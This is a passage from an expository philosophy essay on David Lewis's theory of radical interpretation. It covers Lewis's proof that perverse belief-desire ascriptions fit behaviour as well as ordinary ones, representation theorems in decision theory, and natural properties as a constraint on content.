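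The formula is weak, however, because it requires only that some shared method and some shared values exist, and we can always invent them. For example, even on the mud explanation, we and Mary could share the value of having soup if one's life has been like ours and mud if it has been exactly like hers. Someone with this value would want soup in our position and mud in Mary's. We could combine two methods of reasoning in the same way to account for her strange belief. Lewis clearly did not mean to count such inventions as a method or a system of values, but in 1974 he did not say what disqualifies them.

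Lewis anticipated the complaint that our view of what Karl ought to want is only our opinion. He replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a fair answer from someone who has to interpret Karl, but an interpreter with a taste for mud could give the same one. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, takes "we" to mean human beings, in which case one interpreter's odd tastes would make no difference, though Martians might have other basic values. By 1994 Lewis located the limit on what we can take someone to want in our shared understanding of people, according to which "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". An interpreter who relied on his own taste for mud would then be using the wrong standard.

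### The principles about language

The Principle of Truthfulness connects Karl's attitudes with the meanings of his sentences. Suppose "Ionlay!" is true in Karl's language when a lion is present. Then Karl should want to say "Ionlay!" only when a lion is present, and when he hears somebody else say it, he should believe that one is present. He should also believe that the people he talks to have the same desire and respond in the same way, and that they expect the same of him. Lewis thought of a language as a convention, a practice that depends on people having such interlocking attitudes.

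The Principle of Generativity concerns meanings alone. A finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform, should yield the meaning of every sentence in Karl's language. A Davidsonian truth theory would meet this requirement.

According to the Manifestation Principle, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. Unless he has a reason for secrecy or deceit, the sentences someone could get him to say should mostly express things he believes. Lewis thought there should be a similar principle for desires, but did not see how to state it.

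Finally, the Triangle Principle requires Karl's attitudes to be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, and Karl believes to degree 0.9 what "Ionlay!" expresses, then he believes to degree 0.9 that a lion is present.

### Attitudes first, language afterwards

Lewis compares three orders in which the mighty knower might apply these principles. In the first, which he models on Davidson's work, the knower interprets Karl's language before ascribing desires to him. The knower uses Charity to make a first guess at Karl's beliefs, and uses the guess to identify occasions when Karl might be lying. He uses the rest of Karl's speech to work out which sentences Karl accepts. He then assigns meanings to the sentences, adjusting Karl's beliefs as he goes. He waits until then to consider all of Karl's behaviour and look for desires that would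 make sense of it. If the result changes his view of when Karl might be lying, he repeats the process until the results stop changing.

Lewis objects that this procedure uses Karl's other behaviour to correct his desires but not his beliefs. Suppose Karl seems to say that the ice on a pond is safe, yet walks the long way round it every evening. His detour may show that he doubts the ice is safe, which would mean the interpreter has misunderstood his sentence. But the procedure has the interpreter fix Karl's belief first, so the interpreter would have to suppose that Karl likes long walks. Lewis also objects that the procedure makes no use of Truthfulness, and so neglects the role of language in people's dealings with one another.

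Lewis prefers to begin with everything Karl does, including his speech. Rationalization and Charity settle all of Karl's attitudes together, including attitudes about speaking, such as wanting not to say "Ionlay!" when there is no lion. The knower can then use Truthfulness and Generativity to work out what Karl's sentences mean, and the Triangle Principle to restate Karl's attitudes in Karl's own words. The Manifestation Principle adds no further constraint at that stage.

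If this failed, the knower could try every complete combination of attitudes and meanings and keep the one that best satisfied all six principles. Lewis did not think this would be a great defeat, since he was not looking for a practical method.

In Lewis's preferred order, the knower settles Karl's desires before working out what his words mean, and counts his speech as behaviour when doing so. If Rationalization and Charity leave open what Karl wants, working out the meanings of his words afterwards cannot settle it. This is why Mary's saying "I wanted mushroom soup" did not rule out the mud explanation.

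Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, doubts that Lewis can keep thought prior to language. In the 1980s Lewis replied to Hilary Putnam's argument that almost any interpretation of our words would make our theories true. His reply was an account of language on which, roughly, the right interpretation is whichever acceptable one comes closest to making the speaker's whole theory true. Lewis remarked that it would be better to start with attitudes, but Stalnaker does not see how to turn this account into one about thought without assuming that thoughts are built like sentences, which Lewis did not want to assume. The objection seems to have less force against Lewis's 1974 method, which assigns probabilities and utilities to Karl as a whole and does not need to say what the parts of his thoughts refer to.

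### The status of the principles

Lewis takes his principles from what he calls our general theory of persons, a body of common sense about how people's beliefs, desires and words relate to what they perceive and do. He thinks this theory partly defines belief and desire. Something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to the principles. The theory also includes the empirical claim that nearly every human being has such a system. Karl might turn out to have no beliefs or desires, but he could not have any that completely violated the principles.

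This limits what Lewis can use. If he added a discovery that only neuroscientists know about, he would no longer be explaining what ordinary people mean by "belief" and "desire". He accepts decision theory, despite its unfamiliar notation, because it works out the consequences of platitudes about choice.

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis compares this common understanding, which he now calls folk psychology, to knowledge of grammar. People can tell which explanations of behaviour conform to it, though they cannot state its rules. Finding the rules therefore takes more than collecting platitudes, which he had once thought was enough. Folk psychology associates each mental state with a causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. For example, a desire for soup typically makes someone order soup if she believes that ordering it will get her some.

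This threatens to be circular, since the role of a desire involves beliefs and vice versa. Lewis avoids the circle by defining all the states at once, a technique he takes from Frank Ramsey. We describe the whole network of causes and effects without using mental terms for the states in it, and say that beliefs and desires are whatever states occupy the corresponding places. Scientists can then find out which physical states those are. In human beings they are presumably patterns of neural activity, but Lewis's definition would also allow currents on a silicon chip or the movements of an enormous number of beer cans. A state that occupies its place imperfectly can still count if it comes close enough.

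Elliott calls this analytic functionalism. Lewis said he did not know whether he was a functionalist, because philosophers disagreed about what the word meant.

### Karl's place among other people

A state's causal role is the role it typically plays, so it matters in whom it typically plays that role. In the postscript to his 1974 paper, reprinted in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) calls his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic". A state of Karl's can count as a desire for fame because of the role it usually plays in human beings, as with the defective calculator.

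Lewis was trying to reconcile two intuitions. It seems possible for someone to have a desire that lacks its usual effects, as a completely paralysed person might. But it also seems odd that Karl's desires should depend on what happens in other people. Lewis's compromise is that the desire is a state inside Karl, but whether it counts as a desire for fame depends partly on the role that state typically plays in other people. Exceptions have to be rare, because a role that the state seldom played in anyone would not be its typical role.

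This makes the mud explanation harder to defend. An interpreter can no longer interpret Mary alone, because he needs a scheme that works for people in general, both as they are and as they might have been. If the state that leads Mary to order soup is the same one that leads other diners to order it, he cannot call it a desire for mud in her and a desire for soup in them. But he could still propose that every diner wants mud and believes that ordering soup will bring it, and the appeal to Karl's kind does not by itself rule this out.

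Karl belongs to broader and narrower kinds, so it may also be unclear which one to consider. If people differed greatly in their internal wiring, Karl's kind might include only Karl and the ways he might have been. Lewis accepts that different choices of kind could assign different desires to Karl, and that what Karl wants would then be indeterminate. We could credit him only with the desires on which all the best schemes agree or, more boldly, with every desire that any of them assigns.

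### How rational Karl has to be

Elliott argues that Lewis never said the correct interpretation is the one that makes Karl as rational as possible, and that Lewis's theory gives him no reason to say so. Many philosophers have read Lewis that way, and the mistake is easy to make because his 1974 paper asks for behaviour with maximum expected utility. But Lewis also asks Karl to conform to the principles only "for the most part, more or less". In *Reduction of Mind*, he describes folk psychology as a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality" and says that a creature can have beliefs and desires without being an ideal decision-maker.

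The difference matters for goals. If Karl, late for a train, searched the same empty drawer for his keys three times, an interpreter who wanted to make him as rational as possible might have to suppose that he enjoys opening drawers or believes that keys can appear in them. An ordinary observer would say that he wants his keys and is flustered, since any sensible understanding of people allows for such slips. An interpreter who insisted on a good reason for every slip would end up ascribing many strange goals.

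Elliott also objects to applying Charity and Rationalization separately. Anandi Hattiangadi had compared them to voters. Charity ranks interpretations by how well Karl's beliefs match his evidence, and Rationalization ranks them by how well his attitudes make sense of his behaviour. A third voter ranks them by naturalness, and the correct interpretation is the best compromise among the three. Elliott points out that neither of the first two rankings takes into account what Karl would have done if he had seen something else. Suppose Karl is afraid of clowns but never meets one. Part of having this fear is that he would run away if he saw a red nose and silly shoes. Since his evidence and behaviour include no such encounter, neither ranking would take the fear into account.

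By 1983 Lewis required an interpretation to make sense of what Karl would do after any course of evidence, including evidence he never receives. Elliott calls this combined requirement "fit". He distinguishes it from "humanity", which includes the presumption that Karl has reasonable basic values and ways of learning. Lewis's original Charity principle mixed humanity with the part of fit that concerns evidence.

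Some critics think the theory is circular, because Karl's evidence depends on what he seems to see, which is itself a fact about his mind. Elliott replies that Lewis did not mean to settle Karl's experiences first. A state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round if round things typically cause it, but it must also produce the sort of beliefs and behaviour that seeing something round normally produces. The interpreter therefore has to work out Karl's experiences, beliefs and desires together, starting from their physical causes and the bodily movements they produce.

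Lewis also doesn't read Karl's preferences directly from his choices and then calculate his beliefs and desires from those preferences. Elliott imagines Karl cycling along a two-lane path when another cyclist comes towards him in the same lane. Karl would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather continue and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. If he finds that he can't change lanes, though, he might conclude that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. Someone who saw only that Karl stopped when he could have continued would wrongly infer that he prefers stopping to continuing. To interpret his choice, we need to know what he learned from being unable to change lanes.

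Elliott is also wary of calling Lewis an interpretationist, because the term often suggests that Karl's attitudes are nothing more than patterns in his evidence and behaviour. Lewis rejected that view, but he also wrote in the postscript that to desire fame is to be assigned that desire by the best scheme for one's kind. This is interpretationism in the sense defined earlier.

Much of Elliott's evidence comes from Lewis's later papers and private letters. Elliott concedes that the 1974 paper suggests several of the readings he rejects, so critics who relied on it had some excuse. Lewis later advised reading that paper "with caution", because it had begun as a conversation with Davidson and he had granted Davidson too much.

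### The credo

Lewis's credo is that two conflicting interpretations of Karl could not both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He gives no proof that common sense contains enough principles to settle every such disagreement. And if he can answer any counterexample by saying that another principle must exist, no counterexample could show him to be wrong.

There is still a reasonable argument for much of what he says. We are far more certain that Mary does not want mud than that Lewis listed every relevant principle, and Lewis admitted that he might have overlooked some. If his list allows the mud explanation, it makes more sense to doubt the list. But he cannot add whatever principles he likes, because they have to come from common sense. In a 1973 letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that an ordinary person should be able to recognise a principle of folk psychology as "something he believed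 all along" once somebody has explained it to him.

This argument works only where we already have a firm opinion about the case. Suppose one interpretation says Karl wants fame for its own sake, and another says he wants it to prove his father wrong. Both motives are ordinary, so if both interpretations satisfied every principle we could think of, for Karl and everyone like him, we might have no opinion about which was correct. We would then have little reason to think we had missed a principle, and it would be more sensible to conclude that Karl's motive was indeterminate.

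The mud explanation is different because nearly everyone rejects it. In 1983 Lewis argued that equally perverse interpretations could fit a person's evidence and behaviour perfectly, so, following his credo, he looked for a further constraint.

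## Why fitting the behaviour does not settle the goals

It takes very little for something to count as maximising utility. Suppose a stone rolls down a hill. If we give utility 1 to the path it takes and 0 to every other path, the stone takes the path with the highest utility. If it had bounced off to the left, we could have given the 1 to that path instead, and the stone would still have maximised utility. The same construction works for a toaster, a chess program or Mary.

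The arithmetic is correct, but it tells us nothing about the stone, because every object maximises some utility function of this kind whatever it does. We also cannot use the function to predict the stone's path, because we need to know the path to write the function down. Ordinary ascriptions are more informative. If Mary prefers soup to salad and believes she will get whichever she orders, she should not order salad.

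Other empty interpretations are just as easy to find. An interpretation on which Mary is indifferent to everything satisfies Lewis's Rationalization Principle, because all her options tie. Interpretations that ascribe strange beliefs rather than strange desires can satisfy it too. Elliott borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Williams, the "option-fatalist", who is always certain that there is only one thing she can do, and always does it. Whatever she wants, her act is the best of the options she thinks she has.

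### Fit across all possible evidence

A stricter test is whether an interpretation also fits what Mary would have done in other circumstances. Suppose she orders the soup, but would have ordered the salad if the waiter had warned her that the mushrooms were bad. An interpretation that gives utility 1 to ordering soup and 0 to everything else fails, because it implies that she would have ordered the soup despite the warning. The ordinary interpretation, on which she wants a pleasant lunch, passes. Lewis's 1983 test is of this kind and covers every course of evidence Mary could receive.

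This is an improvement, because the interpreter now has to explain everything Mary would do by one set of basic values and one initial state of belief, and only evidence can change her beliefs. Previously, when Mary ate her soup contentedly, a defender of the mud explanation could say that she had changed her mind on seeing it. Now he can say so only if the beliefs and values he first gave her imply that seeing soup would change her mind.

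But the empty interpretations can pass this test too. A longer list can give utility 1 to ordering soup after no warning, ordering salad after a warning about the mushrooms, leaving the building after a fire alarm, and so on for every course of evidence. Such a list restates Mary's dispositions and leaves out what she wants. Total indifference also passes, since her options still tie after any evidence.

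An interpreter could exclude these cases by rule, for example by refusing to consider interpretations on which Mary is indifferent to everything or values her own movements for their own sake. Lewis's proof is more troubling because rules like these do not block it. It starts from a reasonable interpretation and turns it into a perverse one with just as much structure.

### Lewis's proof

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gives the proof for a simplified picture in which an interpretation consists of two functions, C and V. C is a probability distribution over possible worlds, representing how the subject is disposed to form beliefs. V assigns each world a number for how good it is by the subject's basic values. When the subject receives evidence E, the worlds incompatible with E get probability 0, and the probabilities of the others are scaled up proportionally so that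 they sum to 1. V stays the same. The value of an act is then its expected utility, with worlds as the outcomes. C and V fit the subject if, after any possible evidence, he would be in a state that causes behaviour at least as valuable as any alternative.

Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if they agree on the subject's evidence and behaviour. They can differ in every other way. Suppose Karl is deciding whether to spend Saturday at the seaside or at home. In one seaside world, the people he never meets are living ordinary lives. In an equivalent world Karl sees, hears and does exactly the same things, but everyone he never observes is in agony. There is a similar pair of worlds in which he stays at home. A reasonable interpretation might give these worlds the following probabilities and values:

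| World | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside, ordinary | 0.38 | 10 |
| Seaside, horrible | 0.02 | −50 |
| Home, ordinary | 0.57 | 5 |
| Home, horrible | 0.03 | −50 |

Karl likes the seaside, thinks it unlikely that strangers are in agony, and would hate it if they were. The values of his two acts are:

Seaside: (0.38 × 10 + 0.02 × (−50)) / 0.40 = 2.8 / 0.40 = 7

Home: (0.57 × 5 + 0.03 × (−50)) / 0.60 = 1.35 / 0.60 = 2.25

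So he goes to the seaside. Now let the two seaside worlds exchange their pairs of numbers. The ordinary one gets probability 0.02 and value −50, and the horrible one gets 0.38 and 10. The value of going to the seaside is now:

(0.02 × (−50) + 0.38 × 10) / 0.40 = 7

We have added the same numbers in a different order, so Karl still goes. But on the new interpretation he is 95 per cent sure that, if he goes, everyone out of his sight will be in agony, and he is glad of it. He would hate for them to be all right. If we also swap the pairs in the two home worlds, he expects and welcomes their agony wherever he spends the day.

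The exchange works in general because evidence and acts never separate equivalent worlds. Group the worlds into classes, so that each class contains all the worlds equivalent to one another. Karl does the same thing in every world of a class, so any act consists of whole classes. He also receives the same evidence in every world of a class, so evidence either rules out the whole class or leaves all of it. For example, if a weather forecast rules out worlds with a total probability of one half and the seaside worlds survive, their probabilities double to 0.76 and 0.04, and their average value is still 7. The value of an act after evidence E is therefore:

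value(act, given E) = sum over classes of C(class, given the act and E) × average V in the class

This formula uses only the total probability of each class and its average value. Exchanging pairs within a class changes neither, so whatever evidence Karl receives, the new interpretation ranks his acts exactly as the old one does. It therefore fits his behaviour equally well.

Lewis notes that any decent world has equivalents that are horrible wherever the subject is not looking. It also has "counterinductive" equivalents, in which the patterns the subject has observed break down everywhere else. We can therefore ascribe absurd beliefs, absurd desires or both to Karl by choosing which worlds to exchange. Researchers who try to infer a machine's reward function from its policy have run into a similar problem.

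In *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, Schwarz uses an alternative to exchanging pairs. He moves the whole probability of a class of worlds onto one of them and gives that world the class's average value. In Karl's case, the horrible seaside world would get probability 0.40 and value 7, and the ordinary one would get probability 0. Schwarz uses this method to produce an agent who is certain that all the emeralds he has not observed are blue. The same choices would fit an agent certain that they were green, red or purple.

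The two interpretations of Karl surely describe different states of mind, since wanting strangers to be well is not the same as wanting them to be in agony. Schwarz likewise regards expecting green emeralds and expecting blue ones as different attitudes. Some other exchanges plausibly change only the notation, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. For example, Schwarz considers two worlds that differ only in that Alice and Bob have traded places, so that each has all the qualities and relationships the other had. He thinks there is a useful notion of belief on which our attitudes do not distinguish such worlds.

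### The simplifications

Lewis called his simplifications "dire". He had left out the causal aspect of rational behaviour, the role of intentions, changes in basic values, the limits of people's logical ability, and the fact that some beliefs, desires and evidence concern which person in the world one is. He conjectured that an account which included all of these would still allow someone to turn reasonable interpretations into perverse ones.

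The causal aspect matters because Lewis himself preferred causal decision theory. On that theory, an agent holds fixed the probabilities of things he cannot influence and asks what each act would bring about. Schwarz points out that the proof does not carry over directly, because the same probabilities now affect the value of every act. Karl's case illustrates this, since his choice of where to spend Saturday has no influence on whether strangers are in agony. After we exchange the seaside worlds alone, the total probability of agony is 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41, and causal decision theory uses this figure for both acts:

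Seaside: 0.41 × 10 + 0.59 × (−50) = −25.4

Home: 0.41 × (−50) + 0.59 × 5 = −17.55

Karl should now stay at home, so the new interpretation no longer fits his behaviour. But if we exchange the home worlds as well, the probability of agony is 0.95 for both acts, and their values return to 7 and 2.25. Causal decision theory therefore rules out the first exchange but not the second. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, reports that Williams has derived the same kind of result for Lewis's own version of causal decision theory.

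Elliott also examines some of the proof's other simplifications. If Karl were less logical, or his values sometimes changed at random, more interpretations would fit him. But systematic changes in value could help the interpreter. Suppose people grew to care more about a partner's welfare whenever they were confident that the relationship was loving. Two interpretations might predict the same behaviour from Karl on the first day of a relationship but differ on whether he has this confidence. They would then give him different values a year later, and predict different behaviour. Elliott doubts that people's values change systematically enough to remove the problem, and it is hard to see how such changes could help with Karl's attitude to strangers he never meets.

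Looking inside Karl's head might help a little. The proof assigns beliefs and values together to his whole physical state, but if separate parts of his brain stored them, we could ask what he would do with the same beliefs and different values. Elliott shows that such recombinations can distinguish some interpretations that would otherwise be tied, possibly including those that move all the probability of a class onto one world. But they cannot rule out a straight exchange of "ordinary" and "horrible", because whatever values we combine with Karl's beliefs, we can make the same exchange in both.

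### Representation theorems

Some well-known theorems in decision theory seem to contradict Lewis. Ramsey stated an early one in the 1920s, and the statistician Leonard Savage published the most influential in 1954. Each theorem lists conditions on an agent's preferences. One is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers soup to salad and salad to bread also prefers soup to bread. If the agent meets all the conditions, only one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit, will produce a ranking by expected utility that matches his preferences. A similar theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, published before Savage's, assumes lotteries with stated probabilities, so it determines only the agent's utilities.

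The theorems are correct, but they can be applied only after someone has described the outcomes, and a radical interpreter still has to work out how to describe them. Savage starts with a set of states the world might be in and a set of consequences the agent cares about, and treats an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. If the analyst has labelled one consequence "a day at the seaside", he can use the theorem to infer how much Karl values it, but not whether Karl values it for the sea air or because he expects strangers to suffer while he is there. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries also need described prizes, and Davidson had made a similar complaint about Ramsey's wagers.

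Savage also assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose Karl is indifferent between two bets on a football match, one of which pays a bottle of wine if his team wins and the other the same bottle if it loses. The natural conclusion is that he thinks each result equally likely. If the wine has a utility of 10 for him either way, each bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. But perhaps he thinks his team has only a 0.2 chance of winning, and would enjoy the wine much more at a celebration:

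Wine if the team wins: 0.2 × 25 = 5

Wine if it loses: 0.8 × 6.25 = 5

Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) with utilities of (10, 10) give the same products as probabilities of (0.2, 0.8) with utilities of (25, 6.25). More bets would not separate the two accounts. The second multiplies the utility of every prize by 2.5 in the state where the team wins and by 0.625 in the state where it loses, but the different probabilities cancel this out, so every bet on the match keeps its expected utility. Karl also ranks the prizes in the same order within each state, so his preferences satisfy Savage's conditions on either account. The theorem selects the first account only because Savage does not consider accounts in which utility depends on the state.

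A defender of Savage could say that wine at a celebration and wine after a defeat are different consequences. That would restore the assumption that a consequence's value does not depend on the state. But Savage also needs every function from states to consequences to represent an act. One of these functions gives Karl wine at a victory celebration in the state where his team loses, and no possible act does that. Elliott observes that coarser descriptions of consequences make Savage's acts more plausible, and that later theorems use weaker assumptions about which acts exist. But coarser descriptions also make it more likely that a consequence's value will depend on the state.

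Elliott thinks these complaints about Savage miss the main reason the theorems do not conflict with Lewis. The theorems derive beliefs and desires from preferences. To use them, an interpreter must first derive Karl's preferences from his choices, and Elliott argues that the interpreter cannot do this.

Lewis's evidence is what Karl does and what he would do if he had seen or heard something else. Suppose Karl would most like to swim, then to walk, then to read, then to sleep. He swims. To find out whether he prefers reading to sleeping, we would have to give him evidence that rules out swimming and walking and tells him nothing else. But his evidence comes through his senses. A red flag on the beach might stop him swimming, but it would also tell him about the weather and so might change what he thinks of a walk. Among the other obstacles Elliott mentions, Karl's choice may only break a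 tie, and which options he thinks he has depends on beliefs the interpreter does not yet know.

Economists often ask instead what Karl would choose if certain options were the only ones he had. Elliott objects, as in his cyclist example, that losing options changes what Karl believes. Severe restrictions make the problem worse. If Karl knew he could only recite the alphabet or lie down in the road, he would have to believe something very odd about his situation, and his choice would show only what he prefers given that belief.

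Elliott concludes that the problem is worse than the proof suggests, since choices may not determine even Karl's attitudes to his own behaviour and evidence. In his later paper, he adds that the theorems' conditions are stronger than decision theory requires. Karl's preferences conform to decision theory if at least one combination of probabilities and utilities represents them. The extra conditions are there to ensure that only one does, and folk psychology gives us no reason to think that Karl satisfies them.

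The best reply for the theorems is that bets could reveal what Karl thinks about things he never observes. We could offer him a choice between a bottle of wine if distant strangers are well and the same bottle if they are in agony. He should take the first bet on the reasonable interpretation and the second on the perverse one. Schwarz makes this reply with bets on unobserved emeralds. If the possible acts include such bets, a full description of someone's acts can settle what colour the emeralds are. In the extreme case, each class of equivalent worlds contains only one world, which leaves nothing to exchange. Schwarz is undecided, but thinks causal decision theory might need few further constraints for bets to reveal such beliefs.

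The reply is a good one if we already know what Karl takes the bets to be. An economist who explains a bet to him in English can reasonably assume that he understands it. A radical interpreter can observe only that Karl signs one slip of paper and not another. In some of the worlds where Karl signs the first slip and receives the wine, strangers are in agony and the bookmaker pays out because they are. We can give those worlds the probabilities and values of the ordinary ones. On this interpretation, Karl signs the first slip because he expects the agony and expects the bookmaker to reward him for betting on it. Savage's framework excludes this possibility by defining each act by what it yields in each state. A radical interpreter cannot assume that definition, because Karl's understanding of the bet is part of what the interpreter has to discover.

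### How finely to describe outcomes

Whether preferences count as consistent also depends on how we describe the outcomes. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) includes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples you politely take the small one. Your preferences seem circular, though nobody would call you irrational. They are no longer circular once we treat taking the big apple and leaving your friend the small one as a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving the orange.

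The philosopher John Broome asked how far this could go. His character Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he had turned down the mountains, but not if he had only turned down Rome. If these are two outcomes, his preferences form a consistent ranking:

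home, having turned down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having turned down mountaineering

But anyone can make this move. If every outcome includes the alternative that the agent rejected, then no outcome appears in two different pairwise choices, so these choices cannot form a circle. Transitivity would then rule out no pattern of choice. "Where will it all end?", Broome asks in a passage Mamou quotes. We could even describe the stone on the hill as maximising utility, if we treat each path as a separate outcome and give the highest utility to whichever path the stone takes.

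Broome directed the argument at followers of David Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational in itself, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a moderate Humean as one who adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that break transitivity. Broome argues that this addition has no effect on practical choices unless something limits how finely we may distinguish outcomes.

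Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires people to be indifferent between them where no such difference exists. On either proposal, Maurice's defence depends on whether it is reasonable to mind looking cowardly, and the moderate Humean has to accept that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Broome thinks she cannot accept this.

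Mamou defends the moderate Humean. He argues that decision theory starts from a description of the choice that includes everything relevant to the agent, and does not have to determine which descriptions are legitimate. James Dreier had suggested that Maurice's distinction is legitimate if he really cares how staying at home relates to the option he turned down. One sign of this would be that he prefers staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice. Mamou replies that this preference is neither necessary nor sufficient. He describes a woman with the same circle of choices, who would feel homesick in Rome if she knew that she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem just as reasonable, but nothing in her story implies that she has the preference Dreier looks for.

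A radical interpreter cannot start by asking Maurice what he cares about, because that is what the interpreter is trying to determine, though asking may well be enough for judging whether Maurice is rational. Broome's standard is more useful to the interpreter because it can be applied without first knowing Maurice's mind. It also counts against the suggestion that Ona wants the ferry to arrive safely except on the first Tuesday after an eclipse, because it is hard to see how an eclipse could make it rational to stop caring about the passengers.

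Lewis drew a similar lesson from his own proof, and required an interpretation to satisfy the principle of humanity as well as fit the behaviour. But an interpreter who relies on that principle or on Broome's standard still has to explain why an exception for eclipses is less reasonable than an exception for storms. Lewis's answer begins with the naturalness of the properties involved.

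## Natural properties and eligible content

In set theory, an exception for eclipses is as good a way of dividing up the days as an exception for storms. Lewis takes a property to be a class of things, so that to have the property is to belong to the class. These classes can include things that might have existed but never did, so the property of being a donkey is the class of all actual and possible donkeys. Any class counts as a property, even one that contains only a certain teapot, the planet Neptune and a particular left shoe, although nobody has a word for that property or any reason to want one.

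There are too many of these properties for them to explain why some things are alike. Two electrons share infinitely many properties, because infinitely many classes contain them both, but the same is true of an electron and a donkey. Infinitely many classes also contain one electron but not the other. Counting shared properties therefore cannot show that the electrons resemble each other more than either resembles the donkey.

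Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. Some are perfectly natural. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) gives mass, charge, and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks as likely examples, and leaves physicists to complete the list. But Lewis does not define natural properties as the ones physicists talk about, because things would still have resembled one another by sharing natural properties even if physics had been a complete failure.

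The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* suggests "arbitrary" as a better opposite of "natural" in this sense than "artificial". Human involvement does not make a property less natural.

Lewis adopted this distinction late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes it as one of very few topics on which he seriously changed his mind, largely because of the Australian philosopher David Armstrong. He then used it throughout his philosophy, so he did not invent it to rescue his account of belief and desire. For Lewis, two things are perfect duplicates if they have exactly the same perfectly natural properties. The laws of nature are the generalisations in whichever true account of the world best combines simplicity with information, where we judge simplicity by stating each account in terms of perfectly natural properties. An event can be a cause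 only if it involves a fairly natural property, so the motion of molecules in a hot pan causes the butter to melt, but the pan's "having whatever plays the role of heat" is not a further cause.

### Degrees of naturalness

People seldom want to have perfectly natural properties, such as a particular electric charge. Karl may want fame or a long life, and neither is perfectly natural, so naturalness can help us interpret him only if it comes in degrees.

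Lewis proposes that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would consider much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. To define the second property, we need the word "or" and a definition of a spoon, which would be very long.

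Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, describes a toy version of the measure. We define each property in a language whose only predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, then count the connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not", in its shortest definition. The higher the score, the less natural the property. If P and Q are perfectly natural, P scores 0 and "P and Q" scores 1. The predicates have to be restricted because otherwise we could invent one for any property and define it in one word. We have to use the shortest definition because even a simple property has roundabout ones. For example, the charged things are exactly the things that are "charged or a fish, and charged or not a fish".

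Theodore Sider raised a difficulty for the proposal in 1995. Being green has no short definition in terms of charge and mass. We might have to list infinitely many arrangements of particles that would make something green, and the definitions of many stranger properties would be infinite too. Green and these stranger properties would then count as equally natural. Lewis says that the chains of definition leading to cats, pencils and puddles are long, but that those leading to utterly miscellaneous classes would be far longer. He does not say how to compare chains that never end. Most philosophers who use the notion still treat length as a rough guide, which is easiest to trust when one property's definition is just another's with a clause added.

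### Green, grue and a desire about Mondays

Lewis brings natural properties into his principle of charity by adding that reasonable attitudes have eligible content, meaning content that is not severely unnatural.

His example for belief uses the word "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future date, such as the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is green and therefore also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones that stay buried until 2100 are blue.

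Suppose Karl has seen many emeralds. We would ordinarily say he believes that all emeralds are green, but a perverse interpreter says he believes that they are all grue. Karl's evidence cannot settle which interpretation is right, because both hypotheses predict what he has seen equally well. Suppose that before seeing any emeralds, he gives a probability of 0.1 to the green hypothesis and 0.001 to the grue one. Each emerald he sees raises both probabilities by the same factor, so the green hypothesis stays a hundred times more probable. If the starting probabilities were swapped, the grue hypothesis would stay a hundred times more probable. His eventual beliefs about buried emeralds therefore depend on how he was disposed to learn before he saw any emeralds.

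If "green", "blue" and "observed before 2100" stood for perfectly natural properties, being green would score 0 on the toy measure and being grue would score 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more natural properties are better guides to unobserved cases, so a rational person with Karl's evidence would expect the buried emeralds to be green. On this account, charity rules out interpretations that make Karl irrational for no reason, so other things being equal, he believes emeralds are green.

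Karl should have some beliefs with complicated contents, so the presumption cannot be that he has none. If he knows that the emerald in front of him is green and that he is observing it before 2100, he ought to believe that it is grue. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability must be nearly certain of countless propositions that take pages to state. Lewis needs to say which of Karl's many contents should be natural, but his formula does not specify this. I think the most sensible reading is that the presumption concerns the overall pattern of Karl's expectations, such as what he would predict about emeralds he has not seen. This agrees with Lewis's remark that charity is really about inductive biases and basic values.

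Lewis contrasts two basic desires. One is for a long life. The other is for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. He takes the content of a desire to be a property that the subject wants to have, so he can compare the two properties directly.

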